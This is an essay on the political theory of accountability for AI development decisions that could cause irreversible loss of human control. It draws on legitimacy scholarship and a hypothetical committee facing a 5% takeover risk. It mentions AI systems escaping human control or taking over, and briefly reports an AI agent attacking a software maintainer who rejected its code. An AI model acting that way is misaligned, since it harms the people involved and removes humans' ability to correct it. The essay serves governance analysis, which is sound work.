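# The accountability gap when AI decisions could have irreversible outcomes

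## What accountability is and how an irreversible outcome removes it

Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. Governments answer to voters at elections, defendants to courts at trials, and managers to the boards that appoint them. The word comes from bookkeeping. As Bovens recounts in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), William I of England ordered landowners in 1085 to declare their possessions, which royal agents then valued and listed in the Domesday Books. Today it is rulers who must account to their citizens.

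Elections and trials judge conduct after it happens, so they work only if voters and judges are still there when the results are known. Some decisions about advanced AI could go so wrong that everyone dies or an AI system is permanently beyond human control. No electorate, court or successor could then question the people who made the decision. An accountability gap, in this sense, is a situation in which a wrong decision would destroy or disable everyone who could judge it.

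Suppose a committee of ten company executives and government officials must decide whether to let an AI system direct its own further development, without humans approving each step. The members know that if they say yes, there is a 5% chance that humans permanently lose control of the system. It would keep acting against people's wishes, and nobody could ever stop, correct or replace it. Otherwise, the world gets the benefits the committee hoped for.

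The committee and its 5% are invented, but the decision has real counterparts. In a Guardian interview quoted in Futurism's *Risky Business*, Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the AI company Anthropic, described letting powerful AI train other AI as "maybe the biggest decision or scariest thing to do". The committee also has a fictional precedent. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario of how AI development might go, company leaders and government officials have built a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It does what they want, which gives them power over the fate of humanity.

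### The steps of the relation

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met their responsibilities, and impose sanctions if they have not. Bovens starts from an actor's obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Together, the two definitions give four steps: a standard, an explanation, a judgement and a sanction.

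For the committee, the standard might be a statute, a company charter or a published safety policy. Grant and Keohane distinguish two kinds of abuse that accountability is meant to expose. One is using power without authorization, that is, without first being given the right to decide. The other, which even an authorized committee could commit, is making a decision that the people entitled to judge it find unwise or unjust.

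The explanation must go to a specific forum, and that forum must be able to question it. Bovens argues that publishing documents is not enough, because transparency need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. A committee that issued a long justification but took no questions would not be accountable either.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions. Some require only reporting, debate and judgement. Bovens includes sanctions because, in his view, the possibility of them, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates accountability from a non-committal supply of information. He prefers the broader word "consequences", partly because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but can still be very effective in securing redress. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same test to AI companies.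 It calls for laboratories to record a named person for every consequential decision, but warns that a record by itself provides only answerability, and that the name serves no purpose if the record can't change anything.

Grant and Keohane require general recognition that the standards are legitimate and that each party has the authority it claims. Force therefore does not qualify as a sanction in this sense, and a state that attacks another to punish it is coercing it rather than holding it to account.

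### Judging afterwards and constraining beforehand

Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability from checks and balances. Checks and balances make a binding decision depend on the cooperation of people with different institutional interests, which prevents officials from overstepping their limits. Accountability mechanisms "always operate after the fact", when they expose an action, judge it and attach a sanction to it. In the US Constitution, the presidential veto is a check because it stops a bill before it becomes law, while impeachment is an accountability mechanism because Congress uses it to judge conduct that has already taken place.

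Bovens agrees that accountability is retrospective by nature, but he draws the boundary less sharply. He counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences for an actor. He also mentions ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before a European council meeting and may have to change it if they fail to convince the committee. In his usage, a parliament that questioned the ten before their vote and could overrule them would come close to holding them to account, whereas Grant and Keohane would call this arrangement a check.

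The disagreement is mostly about labels, but the timing of scrutiny does make a real difference. A parliament can examine only the forecast and the reasons before it votes, whereas a forum that meets afterwards can also see what happened. A separate name, prior constraint, is therefore useful for any rule, veto or permit that limits a decision before anyone takes it. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that prior constraint is the only form of control over irreversible decisions, because someone must be able to prevent or constrain the decision before its consequences become effectively irreversible.

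Sanctions come after the act, but Grant and Keohane point out that people anticipate them. An official who fears impeachment may never do the impeachable thing. If this deterrence works well enough, the timing of accountability hardly matters, because the fear of judgement prevents the harm and the judgement itself may never be necessary.

But the fear depends on the expectation that a forum will be there. The sanction that a decision-maker should expect for a bad outcome is roughly the probability of that outcome, times the probability that a forum survives it and acts, times the severity of the sanction. For a minister who approves a bridge with a 5% chance of collapse, that is 0.05, times a number fairly close to 1, times the loss of a career. For the ten, the middle term is zero, so the expected sanction is zero however harsh the legal penalty. The members might be careful anyway, since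 they would share everyone else's fate, but that would be self-preservation rather than accountability. A forum could also punish them for taking the risk, but only if the bad outcome didn't happen.

### Forum, sanction and remedy

An irreversible outcome is one that no later decision can undo. Such outcomes are common, and most of them do not prevent accountability. A wrong choice can destroy three things: the forum that would judge it, the sanction against the people who made it, and the remedy that would repair the harm or compensate the victims. Ordinary irreversible harm usually destroys only the remedy, so the people responsible can still be judged and sanctioned.

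If a state executes a man and new evidence clears him ten years later, nobody can do anything for him. But the courts still exist and can quash the conviction. A legislature can hold an inquiry, and a prosecutor who hid evidence can lose office or go to prison. The state can also pay the man's family, which is a partial remedy for them.

A large dam can flood a valley and scatter the people who lived there, and their communities do not come back even if engineers later drain the reservoir. The dam's funders can still be sanctioned for this permanent harm. In the 1980s, environmental campaigners used domestic political institutions to put pressure on the World Bank over its loans for dam projects. Grant and Keohane expected the criticism to make the Bank very reluctant to build big dams again, even where a dam would help development, so the sanction was, if anything, too effective.

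War is the hardest of the ordinary cases, because it kills on a large scale and can wreck institutions. In an earlier draft of their article, Grant and Keohane (2004) discuss Slobodan Milošević, the former president of Serbia, and cite substantial evidence that he ordered ethnic cleansing, which led to thousands of deaths. They classify NATO's 1999 war against Serbia as coercion, along with the American pressure on Serbia to deliver him for trial. But Serbian voters had defeated him at an election, he lost power when he tried to claim victory by fraud, and he then had to appear before an international court in The Hague. Both forums, the voters and the court, survived the harm. Milošević died in his cell in 2006, before the court reached a verdict, so the court could not sanction him. A sanction can also fail while the offender is alive if he is judgment-proof, meaning that he cannot pay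 what the harm calls for or is beyond the reach of the penalty. In either situation, the forum can still establish what happened and who was at fault.

Bovens lists five purposes of accountability. Three are direct: it lets citizens control those who govern, guards against concentrations of power, and makes officials learn from failure. Two are indirect: it supports the legitimacy of government and provides a kind of public catharsis, for which he cites the war crimes tribunals from Nuremberg and Tokyo onwards. All five require a forum, but none requires anyone to undo the harm. After a wrongful execution, for example, a minister can still lose an election and the rules of evidence can still change.

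If the catastrophe to which the committee assigned a 5% chance happens, the remedy, the sanction and the forum are all lost at once. There is no remedy, by definition, because nobody can regain control. Depending on the kind of catastrophe, judges and legislators may be dead, or alive and issuing rulings that change nothing, but in neither case can they impose anything on the ten committee members. An AI system that had taken over might itself punish the committee, but this would not count as accountability on Grant and Keohane's definition, since nobody would have recognised the system's authority to judge.

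Having several forums, the usual safeguard, would not help after a permanent loss of control. Bovens points out that public officials in a democracy face at least five kinds of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), which ask different questions and apply different criteria. This is often a nuisance for the officials, but it also means that if a parliament ignores misconduct, a court or a newspaper may not. The safeguard works because forums tend to fail separately and for different reasons. Permanent loss of control would disable all of them at once, and adding a sixth would help only if it could act before control was lost.

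### Why this is not the responsibility gap

The accountability gap is easy to confuse with the "responsibility gap", a well-known problem in the philosophy of AI. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely among alternatives. Machines that learn while they operate weaken that control. In one of his examples, an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a business meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own parameters since installation, so nobody could have predicted this behaviour. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control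 to be responsible. He argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept the gap.

Philosophers have argued over this conclusion ever since. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes replies ranging from those of "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be closed, to those of "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb whatever uncertainty remains. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reject both positions and divide the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Their public accountability gap sounds closest to the committee's case, but it concerns a citizen who is still there to ask a public agency for an explanation and cannot get one, because discretion has moved to technical experts and private contractors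 whose work is hard to scrutinise.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing in *No One to Blame* that in some arrangements no amount of effort will produce accountability, because no actor in them can justify conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. They examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, after an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project for rejecting its contribution. They found 17 of their 20 conditions for unaccountability. The agent's human operator remained unknown, leaving the agent as the only identifiable actor.

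The committee presents the reverse problem. In the elevator case a court is available but there is no culprit, whereas the committee's culprits would be obvious to anyone in a position to look. Its ten members are identifiable, know the odds and are free to refuse, so they meet Matthias's conditions for responsibility. They could not excuse themselves by saying that the system's later behaviour was unpredictable, because they knowingly chose the 5% risk. Matthias leaves room for this kind of blame when he notes that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without properly advertising their dangers.

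The two problems therefore need different solutions. Better record-keeping, explainable systems and stricter liability rules may help a court find the person at fault, but they do not help if no court remains. The phrase "AI accountability gap" adds to the confusion, because most writers use it for failures between parties who both still exist. For example, Lechterman's *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021) proposes that such gaps appear when the parties disagree about who owes an account to whom, or when they agree but systematically fail to deliver it.

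### Power and the right to use it

The ten can approve the system, which shows that they have power but not that their power is legitimate. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others. Grant and Keohane describe two views of where this right comes from, and each implies a different forum. On the delegation view, legitimate power comes from the consent of those who entrust it, and power-holders answer to them. Delegation distinguishes authority from raw power on this view, so nobody can claim authority on the basis of wealth or superior force. On the participation view, power-holders answer to the people their decisions affect. The two views can diverge widely. The World Bank, for example, answers to the governments that fund and direct it, but its critics say it should answer to poor people in the countries where it lends.

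The same divergence would be extreme for the committee. Boards and shareholders gave its executives their powers, and one government, or a few, gave its officials theirs. But the committee's decisions would affect everyone alive and any later generations. Grant and Keohane observe that no body even remotely representative of the world's population authorized the creation of states or multinational firms. So the committee's legitimacy would be open to question even if its mistakes were easy to correct.

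A statute could meet part of this objection. If a parliament passed a law naming the ten and empowering them to decide, they would then have real authorization from the electorate. A parliament can ordinarily take back a power it has granted and punish its misuse. Here a wrong decision would end its ability to do either, and theories of legitimacy disagree about whether the law could still give the ten a right to take the risk.

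## The view that power is legitimate only if its holders can be sanctioned or removed

On one view, no law could give the ten that right, because power is legitimate only while other people can sanction or remove those who hold it. Prior authorization, however democratic, does not make up for losing this ability. Two separate arguments support this view. The removal argument is that decision-makers whom nobody can dismiss are masters rather than agents. The reversal argument is that people who lose a vote have reason to accept the result because they may be able to overturn it later.

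### Masters and agents

In *Accountability*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) models democratic accountability on the relation between a client and an estate agent. The agent acts in the client's name and must tell her what he has done whenever she asks, in terms she can understand. If she dislikes what she hears, she can sanction him, replace him or end the arrangement. She also chooses the standard for judging him, whereas a court has to apply an existing one. Waldron argues that officials stand in the same relation to citizens, because the business of government belongs to the public and officials only conduct it.

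A ruler can mean well without being accountable to his people. In some monarchies the realm belonged to the king, and his sheriffs and tax collectors answered to him. Such a king might swear at his coronation to look after his people, and keep his word, but he was not their agent and they had no standing to dismiss him. Charles I defended this position on the scaffold in 1649, when he told the crowd that a people's liberty did not include a share in government. In Venice, by contrast, everyone agreed that the government conducted public business, and the senate scrutinised officials, but ordinary Venetians were still not entitled to demand an account. Waldron compares people in this position to the beneficiaries of a trust, who can at most go to court over terms that someone else set.

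The philosopher Philip Pettit reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012), he defines freedom as non-domination. A person is unfree if somebody else has an uncontrolled power to interfere in her life, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the good treatment depends on the master's goodwill. States interfere with people by taxing and policing them, and Pettit argues that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling that interference. Waldron thinks Pettit defines republicanism too narrowly, but both believe that people with power must be controlled even if they are benevolent.

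Suppose parliament has passed the law naming the ten. Until they vote, they are fully agents, because parliament can still dismiss them. But a vote to approve the AI system would put that ability at risk, as if a lawyer with a power of attorney staked the client's right to revoke it on a bet with a 5% chance of losing. If the ten lost their bet, they would have installed a master in the strictest sense, an AI system that nobody could ever remove.

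One reply is that a client may agree to such a bet, and that parliament agreed on the public's behalf. John Stuart Mill's discussion of slavery in *On Liberty* (1859) suggests an answer. Mill held that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, and this choice would end it. The parallel is imperfect, because slavery is certain for the person who sells himself and the committee's disaster is not. People are also normally free to accept a 5% risk of death for themselves, as some surgical patients do, but it is harder to see how a parliament could accept one for everybody else.

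Waldron himself, like some other scholars, does not treat sanctions as essential to accountability. In his view, an agent owes an account even when dismissal is not at issue. A US president in a second term cannot lose another presidential election but still has to face public opinion, cares about his reputation and can damage his party. Waldron disagrees with the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that accountability without sanctions is hard to distinguish from moral responsibility. The view that power is legitimate only if others can sanction it requires either Fearon's stricter definition or a broad idea of sanctions that includes disgrace. The broader idea hardly helps the committee, because disgrace also requires a public.

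### Losers who may win next time

The political scientist Juan Linz, in *Democracy's Time Constraints* (1998), described democracy as government *pro tempore*, or for a limited time. Voters lend power for a term and can take it back at the end. The losing side can therefore wait for the next election instead of having to choose between permanent submission and revolt. Adam Przeworski, another political scientist, made a stronger claim, quoted in Andrae's *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (2017): "The essential feature of democracy is that nothing is decided definitively".

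In *The Limits of Legitimation*, Vobruba (2006) asks why people in the European Union accept being outvoted. A unanimous decision is hard to reach but easy to enforce, while a command is easy to issue but hard to enforce. Majority rule falls in between, because only the outvoted minority still has to accept the result. Following the sociologist Georg Simmel, Vobruba argues that the minority may give in because resistance would be useless, which is mere subjugation, or because it recognises the result as the decision of a community to which it belongs. Recognition is more likely if the minority's interests do not differ too much from the majority's in content or intensity, if the minority is not concentrated in one region, and if it can expect to reverse the decision. The more likely a decision seems to be irreversible, the less likely the minority is to accept it.

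Vobruba cites the sociologist Claus Offe for these conditions. Offe came to the subject through the West German disputes of the 1970s and early 1980s, when governments with clear majorities were building nuclear power stations and preparing to station American medium-range missiles, and large protest movements refused to accept that the votes had settled the matter. On 26 November 1983, four days after the West German parliament approved the missiles, Guggenberger and Offe (1983) published an essay in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* on the limits of majority rule. They had written it as the introduction to a book they edited together, *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* (1984) ("at the limits of majority democracy").

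Guggenberger and Offe's examples included the village of Wyhl, on the Upper Rhine, where local people feared that a planned reactor would turn their region into a second Ruhr, Germany's old industrial heartland. They also cited the new missiles, which would cut the warning time before a nuclear attack from about fifteen minutes to six. In disputes like these, they argued, pointing to earlier majority votes made the protests stronger, because people will not let others outvote them on questions of existence. If the state itself puts their survival in doubt, they are in effect back in Hobbes's state of nature, the condition before government in which nobody owes obedience to anyone.

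The theoretical part of the essay starts from John Locke, who thought that the majority must decide because nothing would get done if every member had a veto, as nobles had in the old Polish parliament. But Locke also thought that people must first agree unanimously to form a single political body. The majority's right to rule thus depends on this earlier consent, which a majority can use up. Guggenberger and Offe inferred that an outvoted minority must never lose more than it gains from the peace that a shared decision rule brings. In their view, a majority's mandate is limited in subject and in time, and nobody may "change the world" with 51 percent of the vote. When the journalist Theo Sommer warned that dissolving the majority principle would dissolve democracy, they agreed, but blamed the politicians who were stretching the principle too far by applying it to decisions with effects far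 into the future.

Offe also wrote his own essay, published in English in 1983 as *Political Legitimation through Majority Rule?*. His examples of irreversible decisions, as Andrae reports them, include armaments and radioactive waste, which will shape living conditions for thousands of years like a fact of nature. Andrae adds a distinction between revising a decision and reversing its consequences. A parliament can quickly repeal a nuclear energy law, but the waste still needs safe storage for ten thousand years, so the right to change the law may be worth very little to later majorities.

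The opponents of nuclear power and medium-range missiles who lost in 1983 later got much of what they wanted. The Wyhl reactor was never built, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. To that extent, these were ordinary democratic disputes, in which a minority waits and eventually gets its way. But the nuclear waste remains, and the two countries could scrap the missiles only because they had not fired them.

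People sometimes accept illegitimate decisions and reject legitimate ones, so Vobruba's conditions, which predict when a minority will accept a decision, do not settle who has a right to decide. The reversal argument also needs a moral premise, and the best candidate is equality. Waldron points out that people value majority voting because it is fair and treats citizens as equals. A woman who loses today's vote is still the winners' equal because her vote will count as much as theirs tomorrow. But the winners rule her permanently if their decision means that she never has another vote that matters.

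### The argument applied to the committee

Combined and applied to the committee, the argument runs as follows.

1. A power to decide is legitimate only if, in every outcome that the decision-makers should take seriously, the people at risk could still sanction or remove them.
2. People can sanction or remove decision-makers only through a forum that still exists and is able to act.
3. If the ten approve the AI system, one possible outcome is that no such forum remains.
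4. This outcome has a probability of 5%, so the ten should take it seriously.
5. Therefore the ten have no legitimate power to approve the system.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and most of the controversy is about premise 1. The removal argument supports it directly. The reversal argument supports a stronger claim, that the losers must be able to undo the decision as well as punish whoever made it. Voters can remove the ministers responsible for a wrongful execution or a flooded valley, which satisfies the removal argument but not the reversal argument, because they cannot bring back the dead man or the scattered communities. A permanent loss of control over AI would meet neither argument's requirement.

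Premise 1 has apparent counterexamples. Waldron mentions popes and the old kings of Poland, whose electors chose them for life, and he lists American federal judges among the officials who do not answer to voters. Few people think that judges lack legitimacy for this reason. The usual defence is that Congress can impeach them and higher courts can overrule them. This defence does not apply to an elected king with unchecked power, and a supporter of premise 1 would probably deny that he was a legitimate ruler.

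The premise refers to *every* serious outcome because the exceptions are exactly the cases in which people would have most reason to remove the ten. The ten would still be removable 95% of the time, which is a better record than many governments can offer. But if people can't remove them in the 5% of cases where it matters most, the power to remove them is like a fire insurance policy that lapses whenever there is a fire, which is worthless.

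Premise 2 is close to true by definition. Premise 3 is true of the committee because the example stipulates it, but real failures might be less complete. Survivors who could not stop an AI system might still be able to put ten people in prison. Even then, the removal argument would apply to the system, because nobody could take back its power. Premise 4 assumes that some probabilities are too small to count and that 5% is not one of them.

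The conclusion is about the right to decide, not whether the decision is wise. Even if the ten were the best-informed people alive and approval had the best expected results, they would have no right to choose it for everyone else, just as a brilliant surgeon has no right to operate on someone who has refused.

### An elected majority in the committee's place

The authority of a vote depends on who takes part in it and on what the losers can do afterwards. Many people who object to companies making such decisions would accept them from an elected government or a referendum, even if voters approved the same system by only 51 to 49 percent. But majority rule is not unique to democracies, as the philosopher Norberto Bobbio stresses in *Die Mehrheitsregel* (1981). Aristotle had already noticed that oligarchies and aristocracies also follow the majority of those who take part. The ten could decide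 by six votes to four, and nobody would think this gave them a right to bind the world.

An elected government has a better claim than a company board to make most public decisions. If a board approves a factory that poisons a river, the people downstream can vote out the ministers who granted the permit, but not the board. On this view, though, the government's advantage is largely that voters can remove it, and that advantage disappears in the same 5% of cases as the shareholders' control over the board. Ministers might decide with more expertise or less greed, but giving them the decision would not close the accountability gap.

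The 49 percent have a complaint under both arguments. They cannot reverse the result if it goes wrong, and they have had to trust their survival to the judgement of the other 51 percent. Waldron insists that officials answer to citizens severally as well as jointly, so a government cannot dismiss an individual or a minority by saying that it answers only to "the people". He also points out that in social contract theories, each person must sign the contract themselves, and nobody can be voted into it. Foreigners and children are also at risk but have no vote. Andrae would include people not yet born as well, and treats the demand for reversibility as a way of giving them a part in an imaginary vote on the decision.

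A larger majority would leave fewer losers, and unanimity would leave none among the living. But no procedure could obtain the consent of eight billion people, and Locke's point about the veto would apply fully to any that tried.

Constitutions pose a problem for this line of thought because they are meant to bind later majorities. The German Basic Law of 1949 bars any amendment to certain principles, and North Carolina's constitution of 1776 permanently forbade violations of its bill of rights. If no majority may bind its successors, such clauses look illegitimate. But the German clause protects human dignity and democracy, which later generations need if they are to judge anyone. A generation determined to be rid of the clause could also replace the whole constitution, while the survivors of a permanent loss of control would have no such remedy.

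### Where irreversibility begins to matter

Every decision is irreversible in some respect. When a school closes, some children lose a year that they will not have again, and a change of government cannot bring back people killed in a war. If irreversible effects made a decision illegitimate, no government could act legitimately, so the view needs a threshold.

Andrae calls a decision strictly irreversible if nothing could undo its consequences, and de facto irreversible if undoing them would be prohibitively costly. Costs are prohibitive only if they deter a whole society from an alternative it would prefer. Germany spent more than €100 million on dismantling the Palace of the Republic in Berlin, so that cost was clearly not prohibitive. Changes of currency and the transition from planned to market economies are more borderline. But even strict irreversibility does not distinguish the committee's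 decision, since every war and every execution is also strictly irreversible.

The removal argument allows a clearer threshold because it depends on what happens to the forum rather than on how long the damage lasts. Relatively few decisions could leave nobody to judge them, and these decisions differ in kind from an ordinary war or execution.

The reversal argument has no comparable boundary. Guggenberger and Offe found the same deadlock between majorities and minorities over airports, urban renewal, new media and central databases as over weapons and nuclear energy. They had good reason to worry about all of these, but a government that needed the consent of every minority that felt its way of life was threatened could not build an airport. The argument therefore works better as a warning than as a strict condition of legitimacy, and the warning becomes more serious as the loss becomes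 larger and more permanent.

Both arguments also need a threshold for probability. Guggenberger and Offe reported that local people felt driven out of their homes if officials knowingly accepted a risk of one in ten million that the region would become uninhabitable. If a risk that small were enough, hardly any large technology would pass. The committee's risk of 5% is 500,000 times greater, and the best reply is that a blurred threshold can still leave some cases clearly on one side. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is somewhat arbitrary, but that does not excuse a driver who has drunk a bottle of whisky. This reply works for a risk of 5%, but a committee that estimated one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand could reasonably say that the view did not settle its case.

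### Who holds the voters to account

Voters have power over others, but they vote in secret, owe no one an explanation and keep their vote however badly they use it. So if power is legitimate only when its holders can be removed, the electorate's power seems illegitimate, and so does the power of everyone it appoints. A body that supervised the voters would raise the same question about its own power.

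One reply is that voters are principals, not agents. A client can sack her estate agent without justifying it to anyone, because the house is hers. This reply works to the extent that voters are managing their own affairs, but the winners of an election also decide for the losers.

A better reply uses the reversal argument. Voters do not need a supervisor because each majority is subject to the next, and people who vote to burden others may later be in the minority themselves. This makes voters' unaccountable power tolerable, but only for decisions that the next majority can change. The objection therefore counts against the 51 percent who approve the AI system, since their vote could prevent later majorities from reversing the decision, and the possibility of reversal is what excuses voters from answering to anybody.

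Neither reply covers people who are not yet born. Offe, quoted by Andrae, observed that we will meet our great-grandchildren at most, and that later generations cannot sanction or reproach us at all. Every electorate is in this position when it stores waste or runs up debt. Read strictly, the view implies that no electorate has ever had full legitimacy in its dealings with the future. More plausibly, the requirement is met by degrees, and the most anyone can owe later generations is to leave them their own forums and a reasonable range of choices.

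### When refusal is dangerous too

In the original case, the ten committee members had to choose between a 5% risk and safety. Suppose instead that if they refuse, there is a 3% chance that a less careful developer builds a similar system and permanently loses control of it. Refusing might then also leave nobody to judge them. Premise 1 seems to forbid both options, which is absurd if the ten must choose one.

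The ten exercise power when they refuse to authorize a project, because no one else can authorize it. A supporter could object that they merely leave things as they are, but refusing is still a decision, and people who die as a result would not be wrong to blame them for it.

The stronger reply is that after a refusal, parliament still exists and can act until the danger arrives. It can ask the ten for their reasons, replace them, reverse the decision or act against the other developer. It can do none of this after an approval that goes wrong. Refusal therefore normally keeps the ten accountable for longer, even if waiting has drawbacks of its own. This difference disappears if the danger is imminent and approval is the only way to prevent it.

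For such cases, a supporter could soften premise 1 so that the ten must choose whichever option is less likely to disable every forum. With the numbers above, they should refuse, but if the risk of refusal were 8%, they should approve. The view would then give them one more risk to minimise, rather than a condition that power must meet before anyone may use it. The supporter could instead keep the premise as it stands and accept that in some situations nobody has the right to choose for everyone. The ten would then act without legitimacy whichever way they voted, and would need some other principle to decide how to vote.

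## The view that careful selection and reasons given beforehand are enough

Supporters of careful selection would reject the first premise of that argument. In their view, the ten can have a right to decide even if nobody could punish them afterwards, provided the public's representatives chose them well and the ten explained and defended their reasons before voting. They see sanctions as a way of getting people to decide well, so a society that finds people who would decide well anyway loses little by not having sanctions.

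### What authorization and accountability leave out

Much of the modern debate about acting on other people's behalf starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin discussed two theories that define a representative by formal arrangements. In authorization theories, a representative is someone people have given the right to act for them, while in accountability theories, it is someone who must eventually answer to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin found both incomplete because neither contains a standard for how well a representative behaves while in office. We can use them only to check whether he holds office legitimately or whether voters can punish him.

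Thomas Hobbes thought that subjects authorize their sovereign to act for them. But Keohane (2003) points out in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* that Hobbes's sovereign does not answer to his subjects, so he still counts as representing them even if he ruins them. Accountability theories have a similar fault. A member of parliament who sells his vote for four years and then loses his seat has been fully accountable, but he has represented nobody well. Pitkin thought that accountability theorists really cared about how representatives behave in office, and valued holding them to account afterwards as a means to good conduct.

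If so, there may be other means. A law naming the ten would authorize them, and the prospect of a trial would make them accountable, but we still wouldn't know whether they would choose well. Pitkin held that representatives must choose well and also stay ready to respond to the people they act for, which nobody could do after a permanent loss of control.

### Choosing people who need little control

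The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2009), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, contrasts two ways of getting an agent to do what a principal wants. In the sanctions model, their interests conflict, so the principal has to watch the agent and punish bad behaviour. In the selection model, the principal looks for an agent who already wants the same things for her own reasons, and then mostly leaves her alone.

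Mansbridge's *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (2005) compares choosing politicians to a horse race, in which it is better to pick a horse that wants to run than to rely on the whip. Mansbridge calls politicians who keep to a direction of their own "gyroscopic". Voters change the legislature by electing these politicians, not by changing how they behave.

Fearon's strict definition of accountability requires sanctions, but he thinks elections work largely by selection. His *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) distinguishes voting to punish poor performance from voting to choose good candidates. Term limits are puzzling if elections are mainly a way to punish politicians, because a politician in her last term has no election left to lose. They make more sense if voters think they can recognise a decent person and worry that long careers change people for the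 worse.

Elections may be a poor form of punishment in any case. *The Purpose and Limits of Electoral Accountability* (2023) poses a dilemma for supporters of the standard theory: either voters do not know how well their rulers have performed, or they know but do not vote on that basis. Mansbridge adds that a vote, being a yes or no, conveys very little information, and that politicians seeking re-election have reason to neglect the long term.

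Punishment and close supervision can also do harm. Mansbridge cites an experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, who asked people to solve puzzles in three sessions and paid some of them in the second session only. When the experimenter left the room during the third session, the people who had been paid solved fewer puzzles than those who had not. Mansbridge concludes that tight control can drive out the motivation of legislators and civil servants who already want to do good work. But solving puzzles is very different from holding public office, and an official who has lost some enthusiasm is not necessarily more reckless.

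Mansbridge does not recommend the selection model everywhere. Her 2014 chapter proposed a contingency theory of accountability, in which the right mix of trust and punishment depends on the circumstances. Close monitoring and sanctions are appropriate when there is good reason to distrust officials, but officials should mainly have to explain themselves when there is good reason to trust them. Mansbridge's 2008 working paper, also titled *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, lists conditions that favour selection. The agent's aims should match the principal's, and the agent should have a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. Selection is also efficient when agents are hard to monitor, must act flexibly and face decisions that nobody can predict.

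Decisions about advanced AI seem to fit the last part of this list well. Few members of parliament could check the technical work behind the committee's 5%, and no statute could cover in advance every question the ten might face. The ten's aims also seem to match the public's in the most important respect, since they would share everyone else's fate. Self-preservation is a good enough motive in the selection model, because the principal needs the agent to have a reason of her own, even if it isn't a noble one.

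People who would suffer equally from a disaster may not benefit equally from success. Suppose an ordinary citizen thinks losing control of the system would be 50 times as bad as its promised benefits would be good. She should accept the gamble only if the probability of disaster is below about 2%. A committee member who would lose just as much but gain five times as much, in wealth, power or fame, should accept a probability of up to about 9%. At 5%, he could vote yes, honestly believing that he wanted what she wanted, even though she should refuse.

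Even perfectly public-spirited members could not share the public's attitude to risk, because the public has no single attitude. Some citizens would accept a 5% chance of disaster for a cure for cancer, and others would not accept a one-in-a-million chance. Voters can elect hundreds of legislators with different views to debate one another. Ten people can hardly reflect that range, and they have only one decision to make.

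### An account before the vote

The view requires the ten to explain themselves as well as be carefully selected. Philp (2009), in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability*, argues that scholars often inflate the concept of accountability to serve their theories, and that some of the resulting demands are bad for democratic politics. Like Waldron, he thinks an official can owe an account even if nobody can punish him for what he did.

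Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability: the core concept and its subtypes*, makes much the same argument but keeps one sanction. The people who are owed an explanation must be able to punish officials for refusing to give it, though not necessarily for the decision itself. Otherwise officials would explain only as much as they liked. An ombudsman, for instance, can go to court if an official withholds information.

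This distinction is very useful to a supporter of the selection view, because the sanction Lindberg requires would still be available before the committee votes. Parliament could summon the ten, demand the evidence behind the 5%, and dismiss anyone who would not answer. Lindberg assumes that officials act first and explain later, so the supporter has to require them to explain first.

Mansbridge distinguishes narrative accountability, in which officials give their reasons, from deliberative accountability, in which both sides ask questions and give answers. She would want the deliberative kind here. She suggests that a large enough petition should force officials to defend an unpopular policy at a public hearing. She also suggests that it should trigger an assembly of randomly chosen citizens. Either could take place before the ten voted, and might bring out something they had missed.

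This view runs into difficulty if parliament hears the reasons and finds them bad. If parliament can't stop the vote, the hearing is little more than a formality. If it can, it has a veto, which is a prior constraint, and its members share responsibility for the decision. A supporter of the view can accept this, having claimed only that *later* sanctions are unnecessary. But members of parliament couldn't be sanctioned later either, so their right to let the vote go ahead would also have to depend on how well the voters had chosen them.

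### Juries, judges and central bankers

Most democracies already give great power to people whom they cannot easily punish for using it badly, such as juries, judges and central bankers. If this is acceptable, perhaps it is also acceptable for the ten.

| | Juror in an English criminal trial | US Supreme Court justice | Executive board member, European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | By lot from the electoral register | President nominates, Senate confirms | National leaders appoint |
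| Time in office | One trial | Life | Eight years, not renewable |
| Removal for a bad decision | No | Only by impeachment, which has never removed a justice | No; a court can remove a member for serious misconduct or unfitness |
| Reasons | None | Published opinions | Published accounts, and questions from the European Parliament |
| Correction of mistakes | Appeal against a conviction | A later ruling or a constitutional amendment | The next interest-rate decision, usually within weeks |

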